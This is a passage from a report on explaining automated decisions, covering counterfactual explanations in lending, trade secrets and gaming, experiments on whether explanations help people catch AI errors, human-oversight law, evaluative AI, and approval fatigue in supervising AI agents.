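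In a second invented example, a lender gives one point for every €100 of monthly income and two points for every year in the current job, and deducts one point for every €1,000 of the loan. Applicants need six points. A woman who earns €2,000 a month, has been in her job for a year and wants €20,000 has 20 + 2 − 20 = 2 points. She would have succeeded with an income of €2,400, with three years in her job, or with a loan of €16,000. Many combinations of smaller changes would also have been enough. Nobody can identify the counterfactual with the "smallest" change without first deciding how many euros of income equal a year of work.

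The choice matters because the counterfactual that gives the best advice may be useless for a challenge. If the applicant wants the money soon, borrowing less is most practical. But suppose the lender's records are wrong and she has actually been in her job for four years. Her true total is 8 points, and the lender should have approved the loan. If its letter mentions only the size of the loan, she will borrow less and never discover the mistake. The counterfactual about her job would have shown it to her.

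Features that people cannot change raise the same conflict. The hospital team sensibly removed them from its advice to doctors. A lender that did the same in letters to rejected applicants would also remove "you would have been approved as a man", which an applicant cannot act on but needs as grounds for a complaint. The bank imagined by Martens and colleagues hid this kind of explanation. An organisation should therefore list all the data it used, show which changes to each item would have altered the result, and mark the changes that the person could make.

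Even this list would miss some forms of unfairness. If a lender does not use sex as an input but deducts points for part-time work, changing an applicant's sex in the system does not change the decision, although the rule may still disadvantage women as a group. Detecting this requires comparing the results of many applicants, which a regulator can do but an individual usually cannot.

Advice based on a counterfactual can also go out of date. Suppose the woman stays in her job for two more years, as the letter suggested, and reaches six points. If the lender has meanwhile raised the requirement to eight, it will refuse her again. The first letter described the old rule correctly, but she reasonably read it as a promise. The lender could prevent this by honouring its advice for a fixed period, or at least by saying how long the rule will hold. Otherwise, it should suggest changes that people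 can make quickly and warn them that the rule may change.

Counterfactuals can also vary between similar people. Martens and colleagues point out that some methods produce different explanations after a minor change in the input, and that several explanations for one decision can look inconsistent and unreliable. Two neighbours with nearly the same finances might compare their letters and conclude that the lender had invented the reasons. Both letters could be correct, but the lender would find this hard to prove.

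### Spotting a fault and feeling fairly treated

A person may rate a decision as fair because the explanation helped them check it or because someone took the trouble to explain it, and the rating alone does not show which reason applies.

The studies of the Austrian job-seeker score give some evidence that explanations help people recognise unfairness. Two counsellors objected to the score after learning what its inputs were based on. But the job-seekers, who would most need to challenge a score, understood little of the printed sheets.

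It is also unclear how much the sheets helped anyone else, since every participant received some of them. The participants were assessing a system and an invented case. Someone who has just lost a training place might read more carefully, or be too discouraged to read at all.

In a hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, job-seekers valued an explanation about as much from an error-prone system as from an accurate one. This points to a risk that explanations will reassure people even when a system is unreliable. People may want an employer to treat them with respect, which is a good reason to explain a decision. But an employer could then gain as much goodwill by explaining a carelessly built system as a carefully built one. The experiment does not show whether an explanation would have calmed applicants after a real rejection.

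Martens and colleagues fear that explanations may create an illusion of accountability, and that convincing ones can lead people to accept flawed outputs that harm them. To test this with people affected by decisions, researchers could plant faults in half of the decisions, then record how fair people consider each one and whether they object to it. An explanation that raised the fairness ratings of faulty decisions and reduced objections to them would be harmful, however much people liked it. The test should also include favourable decisions, since people may call a refusal unfair just because it is unwelcome.

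### Complexity, secrecy and gaming

One of companies' main objections to explaining their decisions is that the system is too complex. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms prevented them from identifying those reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, although the withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The duty still applies because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, but lenders no longer have the regulator's explicit guidance on algorithms. EU law is firmer on this point, since the CJEU held that complexity does not release an organisation from the duty to explain. An organisation that cannot explain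 its system may therefore have to choose a simpler one.

Another objection is that explanations reveal trade secrets. Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The CJEU ruled that a company cannot decide by itself to withhold an explanation because it contains trade secrets. The company must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores that the Viennese expert wanted CK to have for comparison. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

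The objection has some substance, even for counterfactuals. Martens and colleagues note that an applicant who learns that an income above $3,000 would have led to approval has also learned the bank's threshold. In the example with points, the three counterfactuals together reveal the entire rule, because each describes an applicant exactly on the borderline, and three such applicants determine a linear rule with three inputs. A competitor could work out that €400 of monthly income counts as much as two years in a job or €4,000 less borrowing. Real credit models usually have more inputs and are often not linear, so one letter would reveal much less, but a competitor or a comparison website would learn more by collecting many letters.

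This is a reason to let an authority see the whole model and give the applicant only what she needs, as the CJEU's procedure allows, but it is a weak reason to give her nothing. She still needs to know which data the lender used and what would have changed her result. The procedure protects applicants only if the authority has the staff and expertise to examine the model and does so in less time than CK had to wait.

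The remaining objection is that people will game the system once they know how it works. An applicant who asks for €20,000 and is told to borrow €16,000 might borrow the other €4,000 elsewhere, which leaves her total debt unchanged and the lender less informed. How serious this is depends on the input. Age is hard to fake, and a lender can check income against payslips. An applicant who really earns more or borrows less has become a better risk, as the lender wanted, and has not gamed the system. An input that people can change without changing what it stands for is a poor one even when it is secret, since some applicants will guess it.

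Gaming is a stronger objection where the subject is trying to deceive the organisation, as in fraud detection. A detailed counterfactual would then serve as instructions for avoiding detection. Both the GDPR and Article 86 allow legislators to restrict the right to an explanation in such cases. Under the GDPR, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the law that creates it must specify its scope and safeguards. A law could therefore allow a welfare agency to keep its warning signs secret from a person under investigation. The agency would still have to give that person some way to challenge a wrong accusation, such as a reviewer who can see the signs and hear the person's side.

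## Whether explanations improve human judgement

A person who challenges a decision depends on a reviewer who can tell when the system was wrong. Many organisations rely on such a reviewer before anyone complains. They put a "human in the loop", a person who reviews, approves or makes the decisions an AI system is involved in. They then add explanations, hoping to improve this person's judgement, and researchers have tested in dozens of experiments whether explanations do so.

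### The case for adding a person

The usual argument for explanations is that people know things the model does not, and an explanation shows them when the model has made a mistake. On this view, people will override the model when it is wrong and accept its advice when it is right, so the person and the AI together will do better than either would alone. Researchers call this complementary performance.

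People probably have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's visa restrictions or a job-seeker's debts, but this does not guarantee better judgement.

Most experiments don't test whether people can improve a decision with information the AI lacks, because participants see the same text or table as the AI and know nothing else about the case. The results may therefore underestimate the judgement of a counsellor who has met the client. The experiments do test whether people notice an AI's mistakes when they can see the evidence.

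### Agreement and recovery

The accuracy of a person working with an AI depends on two rates. Agreement is how often the person answers correctly when the AI's advice is correct. Recovery is how often the person rejects the AI's advice and finds the right answer when the advice is wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the pair's accuracy is *a* × agreement + (1 − *a*) × recovery. Underreliance lowers agreement, and overreliance lowers recovery.

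Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. Its user accepts 70 of the 80 correct answers, changes the other 10 to wrong ones, and corrects 8 of the 20 wrong answers. She ends up with 78 correct answers, two fewer than the AI alone. She can outperform the AI only by correcting more mistakes than she introduces.

To recover from an AI's mistake, a person must both notice it and find the correct answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example in which Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time, and both can tell perfectly when it is right. On their own, Avery gets 80 per cent right and Blake 50 per cent. With the AI, Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent and Blake 55 per cent. Avery does better because Blake is much worse at correcting the errors they both detect.

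### Pairs compared with the better partner

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations helped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments was far more accurate than the participants. In one test with fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with AI 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent. Explanations had moved people closer to the AI's performance, but the AI would have done better alone.

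Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews or book reviews, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the AI and 82 per cent for people alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference (88 per cent). Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on two of the three tasks they lowered it when the AI was wrong.

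Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people and AI working together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the papers. They drew on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in their earlier review. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments had also measured the AI alone.

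Experiments in which the AI gave explanations found larger gains over people working alone than experiments without explanations. This is the most encouraging result for explanations, but it is weak support for the argument as a whole. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them follow it more closely will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand its mistakes.

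### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Testing whether explanations expose mistakes requires looking at right and wrong advice separately. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional language model, half of which were wrong. The researchers varied whether each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave reasons to think the answer was correct, but did not describe how the model had reached it.

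| What came with the answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Because there were only two possible answers, the two middle columns are the rates of agreement and recovery. An explanation raised agreement and lowered recovery, while sources alone raised both. Participants also felt more confident when they had an explanation, even when the answer was wrong, and were much less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question.

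Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 50 per cent, and even the best group did only slightly better than that. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot could answer, and the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Participants might have detected more mistakes on easier questions. They clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases where there was one, so they missed some of the benefit of sources.

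Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction that gave the mistake away. The one about Brazil, for example, put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People followed these three explanations less often than the consistent ones. A consistent explanation of a wrong answer is therefore more dangerous than a contradictory one, which is worrying if models are getting better at writing.

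Deliberately persuasive writing does not seem to add much to this effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and some also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

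Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups. People followed the AI more often when they had an explanation, though the difference was statistically significant only for the neutral explanation. Much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. Participants who read extremely persuasive explanations took longer to decide, and Marusich and colleagues suspect that people did not find the exaggerated language convincing.

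An explanation can improve the overall result without helping anyone recognise a mistake. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance, meaning that people accepted right advice and overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they changed how often people followed the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. For example, if an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and an explanation makes people 5 points more likely to accept any recommendation, appropriate reliance gains 4 points from the right recommendations and loses 1 from the wrong ones, a net gain of 3.

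*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Suppose a person and an AI disagree in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 60 and the person in 40. If the person follows the AI in 60 cases chosen at random, they can expect to get 52 right (36 from the AI and 16 of their own). If they follow it in exactly the 60 cases where it is right, they get all 100. They rely on the AI equally often either way, so telling people to trust it more or less would not raise the score from 52 to 100. They need a way to tell the cases apart, and in practice even an ideal judge would not have enough information to get them all right.

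Guo and colleagues add that if an explanation is computed from the case and the AI's recommendation, a perfectly rational person could have worked out everything in it from those two. It can help real people only by making the information easier to use. Sources, by contrast, can add facts that the person did not have, which fits the results for the questions about Brazil and similar topics.

### Picture puzzles and logic questions

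The strongest recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The participants were science and engineering students, who earned money for each correct answer.

In the first study, 27 students solved up to 16 puzzles in which they chose the missing picture in a grid. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer after each step. The explanation was either a text written by a language model or a heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the AI's output. The screen showed that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time.

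The AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent, while their average confidence stayed at about 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. After the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy did not change significantly (48.8 per cent). With only 27 participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the explanation.

Students were also more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were less confident in their own. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched in about 82 per cent of cases if they had given their own answer the lowest confidence rating, and in 36 per cent if they had given it the highest. This tendency helps only if people's confidence is a good guide to whether they are right.

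The second experiment compared five groups of 20 students on ten hard puzzles each. Cohen and colleagues selected puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students working alone got 24.6 per cent right, while the groups with AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. The AI groups' scores did not differ significantly, whether students saw only the AI's answer or also saw a text, a heatmap or the probability of each option. Even the best group did only about as well as someone who accepted every AI answer.

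The third experiment used ten LSAT logic questions, with answers and explanations by ChatGPT-5. Again, the AI was right on six questions out of ten, and each of four groups had 20 students. This time the explanations made a large difference:

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreement with right advice | Recovery from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
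| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The accuracy in the second row is 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725. Students who read the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, as they must if the argument for explanations is to hold. They were the only group more accurate than the AI, which was right 60 per cent of the time. The group that saw only the AI's answer did worse than the AI, largely because it rejected more than a third of the right answers. Students with the best explanations still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

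The experiment does not show complementary performance, because no group answered the questions without AI. Crowd workers in the pilot by Bansal and colleagues scored 67 per cent without AI, though on different LSAT questions. The students scored much lower when they saw only the AI's answer, so they may have found these questions harder, or wrong advice may have misled them. With 20 people in each group, a few unusually good students could also have affected the result. The AI's accuracy was also artificial, because the researchers had looked for questions that ChatGPT-5 got wrong.

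### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person check the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. They offer this as a reason why explanations help on some tasks and not on others. Their main example is a maze. If an AI only reports that a path through it exists, a person must either trust the AI or search the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall.

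Drawing a path through a maze can show that an exit is reachable, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists. How much a drawn path helps also depends on the question. Fok and Weld expect that if the task were to find the closest of three exits, drawing the path to one exit would hardly help, while drawing the shortest paths to all three would.

Feature attributions rarely let people check whether an AI's answer is correct. For example, an AI that judges the tone of a film review might highlight praise for the special effects and conclude that the review is positive. This explanation is plausible, but the answer is wrong because the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. People can also reject a correct answer because the AI gives a bad reason for it.

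To support their account, Fok and Weld compiled 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, they did better together even without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, when the results were already public. A stronger test would have people classify the explanations before anyone knew the results.

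The account fits the experiments by Cohen and colleagues fairly well. A student can read a logical argument and check it against the question, but has to turn a text about shapes back into a picture. The account doesn't explain why the language model's explanations worked so much better than the experts', since both were about the same kind of question and covered the alternative answers. Cohen and colleagues list several differences between their tasks, including the model and the quality of the explanations, and cannot say which mattered.

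Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. A path through a maze is useful even if the AI solved the maze in some other way. This argument is reasonable for a person who wants the right answer, but not for a rejected applicant who wants to challenge a lender's reasons.

Forecasts are hard to judge even with a clear explanation, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened. Nobody can verify today that a job-seeker will be out of work in 210 days. An explanation of the Austrian score could still have revealed a wrong record or an important omission, which a counsellor could have corrected. But if the data were correct, the counsellor would have had little basis for disputing an unwelcome forecast.

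### The legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, one of the rules the EU has postponed, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (the European Commission's *Article 14* has the current text). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that overseers must understand what the system can and cannot do and stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely on the system too much.

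*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the duty to make people who oversee AI systems aware of automation bias. The Act places this duty on the companies that provide the systems, although system design and working conditions also cause overreliance. For example, an employer who gives a counsellor ten minutes per client may encourage more automatic agreement than any feature of the software. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to establish what someone was aware of.

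Knowing that an AI makes mistakes may not be enough for people to oversee it well. The students who solved the picture puzzles knew that the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, but an explanation still raised their confidence without improving their answers. An employer or a regulator could measure oversight more directly by planting known errors among real cases, then counting how many errors the reviewers fix and how many correct outputs they change.

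Green (2021) makes the broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green reads the vast majority of research as suggesting that people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors and biases. A rule that assumes they can gives a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. It also reduces the accountability of the vendors who sell such systems and the policymakers who introduce them. If an Austrian counsellor had approved a wrong score, AMS could have pointed out that the counsellor had the final say, and the blame would have fallen on the person least able to see how the score came about.

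The later experiments support much of Green's objection. The recovery rate, meaning the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, was below 50 per cent in every group for which Kim and colleagues or Cohen and colleagues reported it. Cohen's best group corrected almost half, however, so reviewers are of some use, and without them a job-seeker would have nobody who could add a missing fact. The objection is strongest against organisations that use a reviewer's signature as evidence that a system is safe. To justify that use, an organisation would need to know the reviewer's recovery rate on the organisation's own cases.

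### When the model is better than its reviewer

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2026, the AI alone already did significantly better than people alone on decision tasks. As models improve, it becomes harder for a human reviewer to improve on their answers. Suppose the AI had been right 95 per cent of the time, and the students with the best explanations had still accepted 89.2 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones. Their accuracy would have been 0.95 × 0.892 + 0.05 × 0.475, or 87 per cent, which is 8 points below the AI's. To beat the AI while correcting the same share of its errors, they would have had to accept more than 97.5 per cent of its correct answers.

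People would probably accept more advice from an AI that is rarely wrong, and would then risk overlooking more of its mistakes. Fok and Weld consider it naive to call this meaningful oversight when explanations merely lead people to trust the AI. Where the law requires a person to decide, an explanation could still bring the combined accuracy of the person and the AI close to that of the AI alone, but only because the person had mostly stopped disagreeing with it.

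Better signals about when to doubt the AI can help. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculate how much a person gains from an AI whose confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong. For a person who is right 70 per cent of the time and always chooses the answer more likely to be correct, their formula gives 84 per cent accuracy with an AI that is also right 70 per cent of the time, if a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one 92 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, but whose right answers have the higher confidence score only 64 per cent of the time, the person would reach 81 per cent.

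In one experiment, 110 people judged which colour of dot appeared most often in an animation, with help from an AI. The results confirmed that they did better when the AI's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. This advantage disappears when the person does no better than chance, because the best policy is then always to follow the AI, and the most accurate AI is the best one to use whatever its confidence scores.

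Another way to use people's skill is to divide the cases between them and the AI. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the picture puzzles would have been 69.5 per cent if the AI had decided whenever its top answer was more than 10 percentage points more probable than the next, and students had decided the rest. The same students scored 60.5 per cent when they decided every case. The calculation used 20 people's answers, and no group worked that way. It fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Other interfaces keep the person involved in every case but withhold or balance the AI's advice.

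Whether people make AI decisions more accurate depends on what they can contribute. If a reviewer sees only what the model sees and is worse at the task, an explanation is unlikely to make the pair more accurate than the model alone. Reviewers are more likely to help when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or when they have facts that the model lacks. For example, a counsellor who knows that the agency's records omit a client's temporary job can improve even an excellent model's forecast.

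Accuracy is not the only reason for human review. The American job-seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues strongly preferred a human decision, and an employer can respect that preference without claiming that its recruiters are more accurate than the software. In that case, it should judge the reviewers by whether they listen, give reasons and have the power to change the outcome, and find another way to catch the model's errors.

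## Interfaces that leave the judgement to the person

In many experiments on AI advice, people see the AI's answer and then decide whether to accept it. Some designers blame this order for much of people's overreliance on AI, because a person who has already seen an answer may look only for reasons to agree with it. Their interfaces delay the answer, leave it out, or also present the case against it. All of these require more thinking from the user, so tests have to show whether the extra effort is worthwhile.

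### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think about the decision. Doctors used checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and rules requiring them to exclude an alternative first before AI researchers adopted such steps. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They argued that people rarely study each explanation an AI gives, and instead decide how far to follow the AI from a general impression of its competence. A better explanation therefore will not help unless something makes people read it.

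A study with 199 people in the United States tested three forcing functions. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of cases. In the first design, participants decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

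| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

With forcing, people followed 48 per cent of the AI's wrong suggestions, down from 64 per cent without it. But people without AI still did much better on the same questions, so forcing restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

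Forcing also did not make people more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so an improvement from 8 to 27 per cent on those would by itself have added almost 5 points to the total. The total rose by only one point, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an initial decision to a simple delay.

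### Evidence for and against a person's own idea

Cognitive forcing postpones the AI's recommendation, but the AI still defends only one answer. This is the objection of Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, which illustrates the alternative with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you the right decision and the reasons for it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Miller wants decision tools to be more like Prudence and calls this approach evaluative AI. It works in four steps:

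1. The tool rules out unlikely options without naming a favourite.
2. The person picks one of the remaining options to examine.
3. The tool lists the evidence for and against that option.
4. The person examines other options, compares any two of them, and decides.

In Miller's example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The tool highlights three of them. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and learns that the lesion's colour, its position on the back, its scarring and its occasional bleeding support this diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, its itchiness and a recent change of colour count against it. A contrastive explanation would show why the tool's recommended diagnosis was better than the others, but would not give the best case for any of the others.

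Miller bases evaluative AI on research into how experts decide. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who stayed open to every option did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI is meant to help people test their ideas in this way. Miller recommends it for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about, and accepts that using it will probably take more effort than following a recommendation.

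*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) builds and tests a version that uses a measure called weight of evidence. The weight of a feature *x* for a hypothesis *h* is log(P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)), which compares how common the feature is when the hypothesis is true with how common it is when false. If 60 per cent of expensive houses are new but only 20 per cent of other houses are, being new has a weight of log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, in favour of "expensive". A feature equally common in both groups has a weight of 0, and one rarer among expensive houses has a negative weight.

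In the first experiment, 302 people estimated whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. They divided 100 points among the three price ranges according to how likely each one seemed. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third group saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, but no prediction.

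| What people saw | Brier score (lower is better) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 min |
| Evidence without the prediction | 0.30 | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 min |
| Evidence for and against each price range | 0.27 | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 min |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave to an answer and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better, and confidence improves it only when the answer is right. People who saw the evidence for all three ranges scored best and took no longer than the others. They shared far fewer of the model's mistakes than people who saw its prediction, but disagreed with slightly more of its correct predictions. Since they never saw the prediction, "overreliance" for them means only that they made the same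 mistake as the model.

These results depend on how often the model is wrong. When a model is wrong half the time, any design that makes people follow it less has an advantage. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people who saw the prediction would choose the right price range more often than the evidence group once the model was right in more than about 76 per cent of cases. Above that level, the evidence group would lose more by rejecting correct predictions (6.6 points more often) than it would gain by avoiding wrong ones (20.6 points more often). The true threshold is probably lower, because someone who avoids the model's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one. Evaluative AI therefore looks most promising where the model is only moderately accurate, or where people have information that the model lacks.

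In the second experiment, 95 other people did the same task and explained each choice in writing. Those who saw the evidence for all three ranges referred to it more often than the other groups, and some noticed when two ranges had similar support. One wrote that "both medium or low could be viable". People who saw evidence without a prediction often ignored it and relied on the features of the house, probably because they could not tell what it was evidence for. The evidence could also mislead people, as with one expensive house where all of it favoured the medium range and everyone chose that range.

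A later experiment did not replicate the gain in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who received a recommendation, people who explored the evidence without one, and people who had no AI. Exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given only a recommendation.

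The groups differed in the kind of mistake they made. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, while those who explored the evidence kept about the same standard as people without AI. Benk and Miller give the example of a forensic analyst who starts to accuse suspects on weaker grounds, although the total number of errors stays the same. Knowing more about the task did not prevent this shift. But a lower threshold is not always worse. Participants without AI were already cautious, and in screening for a dangerous disease, for example, missing a case may do more harm than a false alarm.

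Evaluative AI is still at an early stage. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose basing it on computational argumentation, a formal way of representing arguments and counterarguments. They want several models to debate the hypotheses with each other, but describe this as a long-term research programme.

### Arguments on both sides of an answer

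A simpler change is to keep the AI's answer but add an argument against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with high-school graduates who could not easily check the answers themselves. The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person judged eight of the AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

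There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The second also saw its full reasoning trace, and the third a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, written afterwards by another model, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person judged correct. Someone who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust of 40 per cent. Someone who accepted all eight answers, four of them wrong, would have a false trust of 50 per cent.

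| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

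People who read arguments on both sides had the lowest false trust and accepted the fewest mistakes, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read the full trace. Both groups were 60.4 per cent accurate, according to the paper's main table, and in both the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted was 21 points. These figures do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only arguments on both sides improved this ability. People who read both sides were less ready to accept any answer, right or wrong. That scepticism is useful when half of the answers are wrong, but would do more harm with a reliable system.

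With 25 people per group, most of the differences could be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for false trust runs from 32 to 50 per cent for two-sided arguments and from 34 to 51 per cent for full traces. Two comparisons were statistically significant. People who saw both sides were more accurate than people who saw only the answer, and people who saw only the argument for a wrong answer had 1.7 times the odds of accepting it. The second result matters more to designers because it suggests that explanations defending only the given answer are the riskiest.

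The quality of the opposing argument also matters. In the paper's example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes people might make in such a calculation but identified none in the solution. A reader who could not do the calculation could not tell this empty objection from a real one. The two-sided version was up to twice as long as the one-sided version, and Palod and colleagues did not report how long people spent reading it.

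Source documents give people something more solid to check. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Those with access to the evidence did this successfully whatever kind of explanation they received. About two thirds opened every document. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which offered links, participants clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time. Warren and colleagues think it helped that people could read the documents in the same window as the claim.

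### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as editing files, running programs or making purchases, so its user has to judge actions as well as answers. Many agents ask for approval before some of these actions. If they ask too often, users develop approval fatigue: they stop reading the requests and approve them out of habit. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core weakness of this kind of control.

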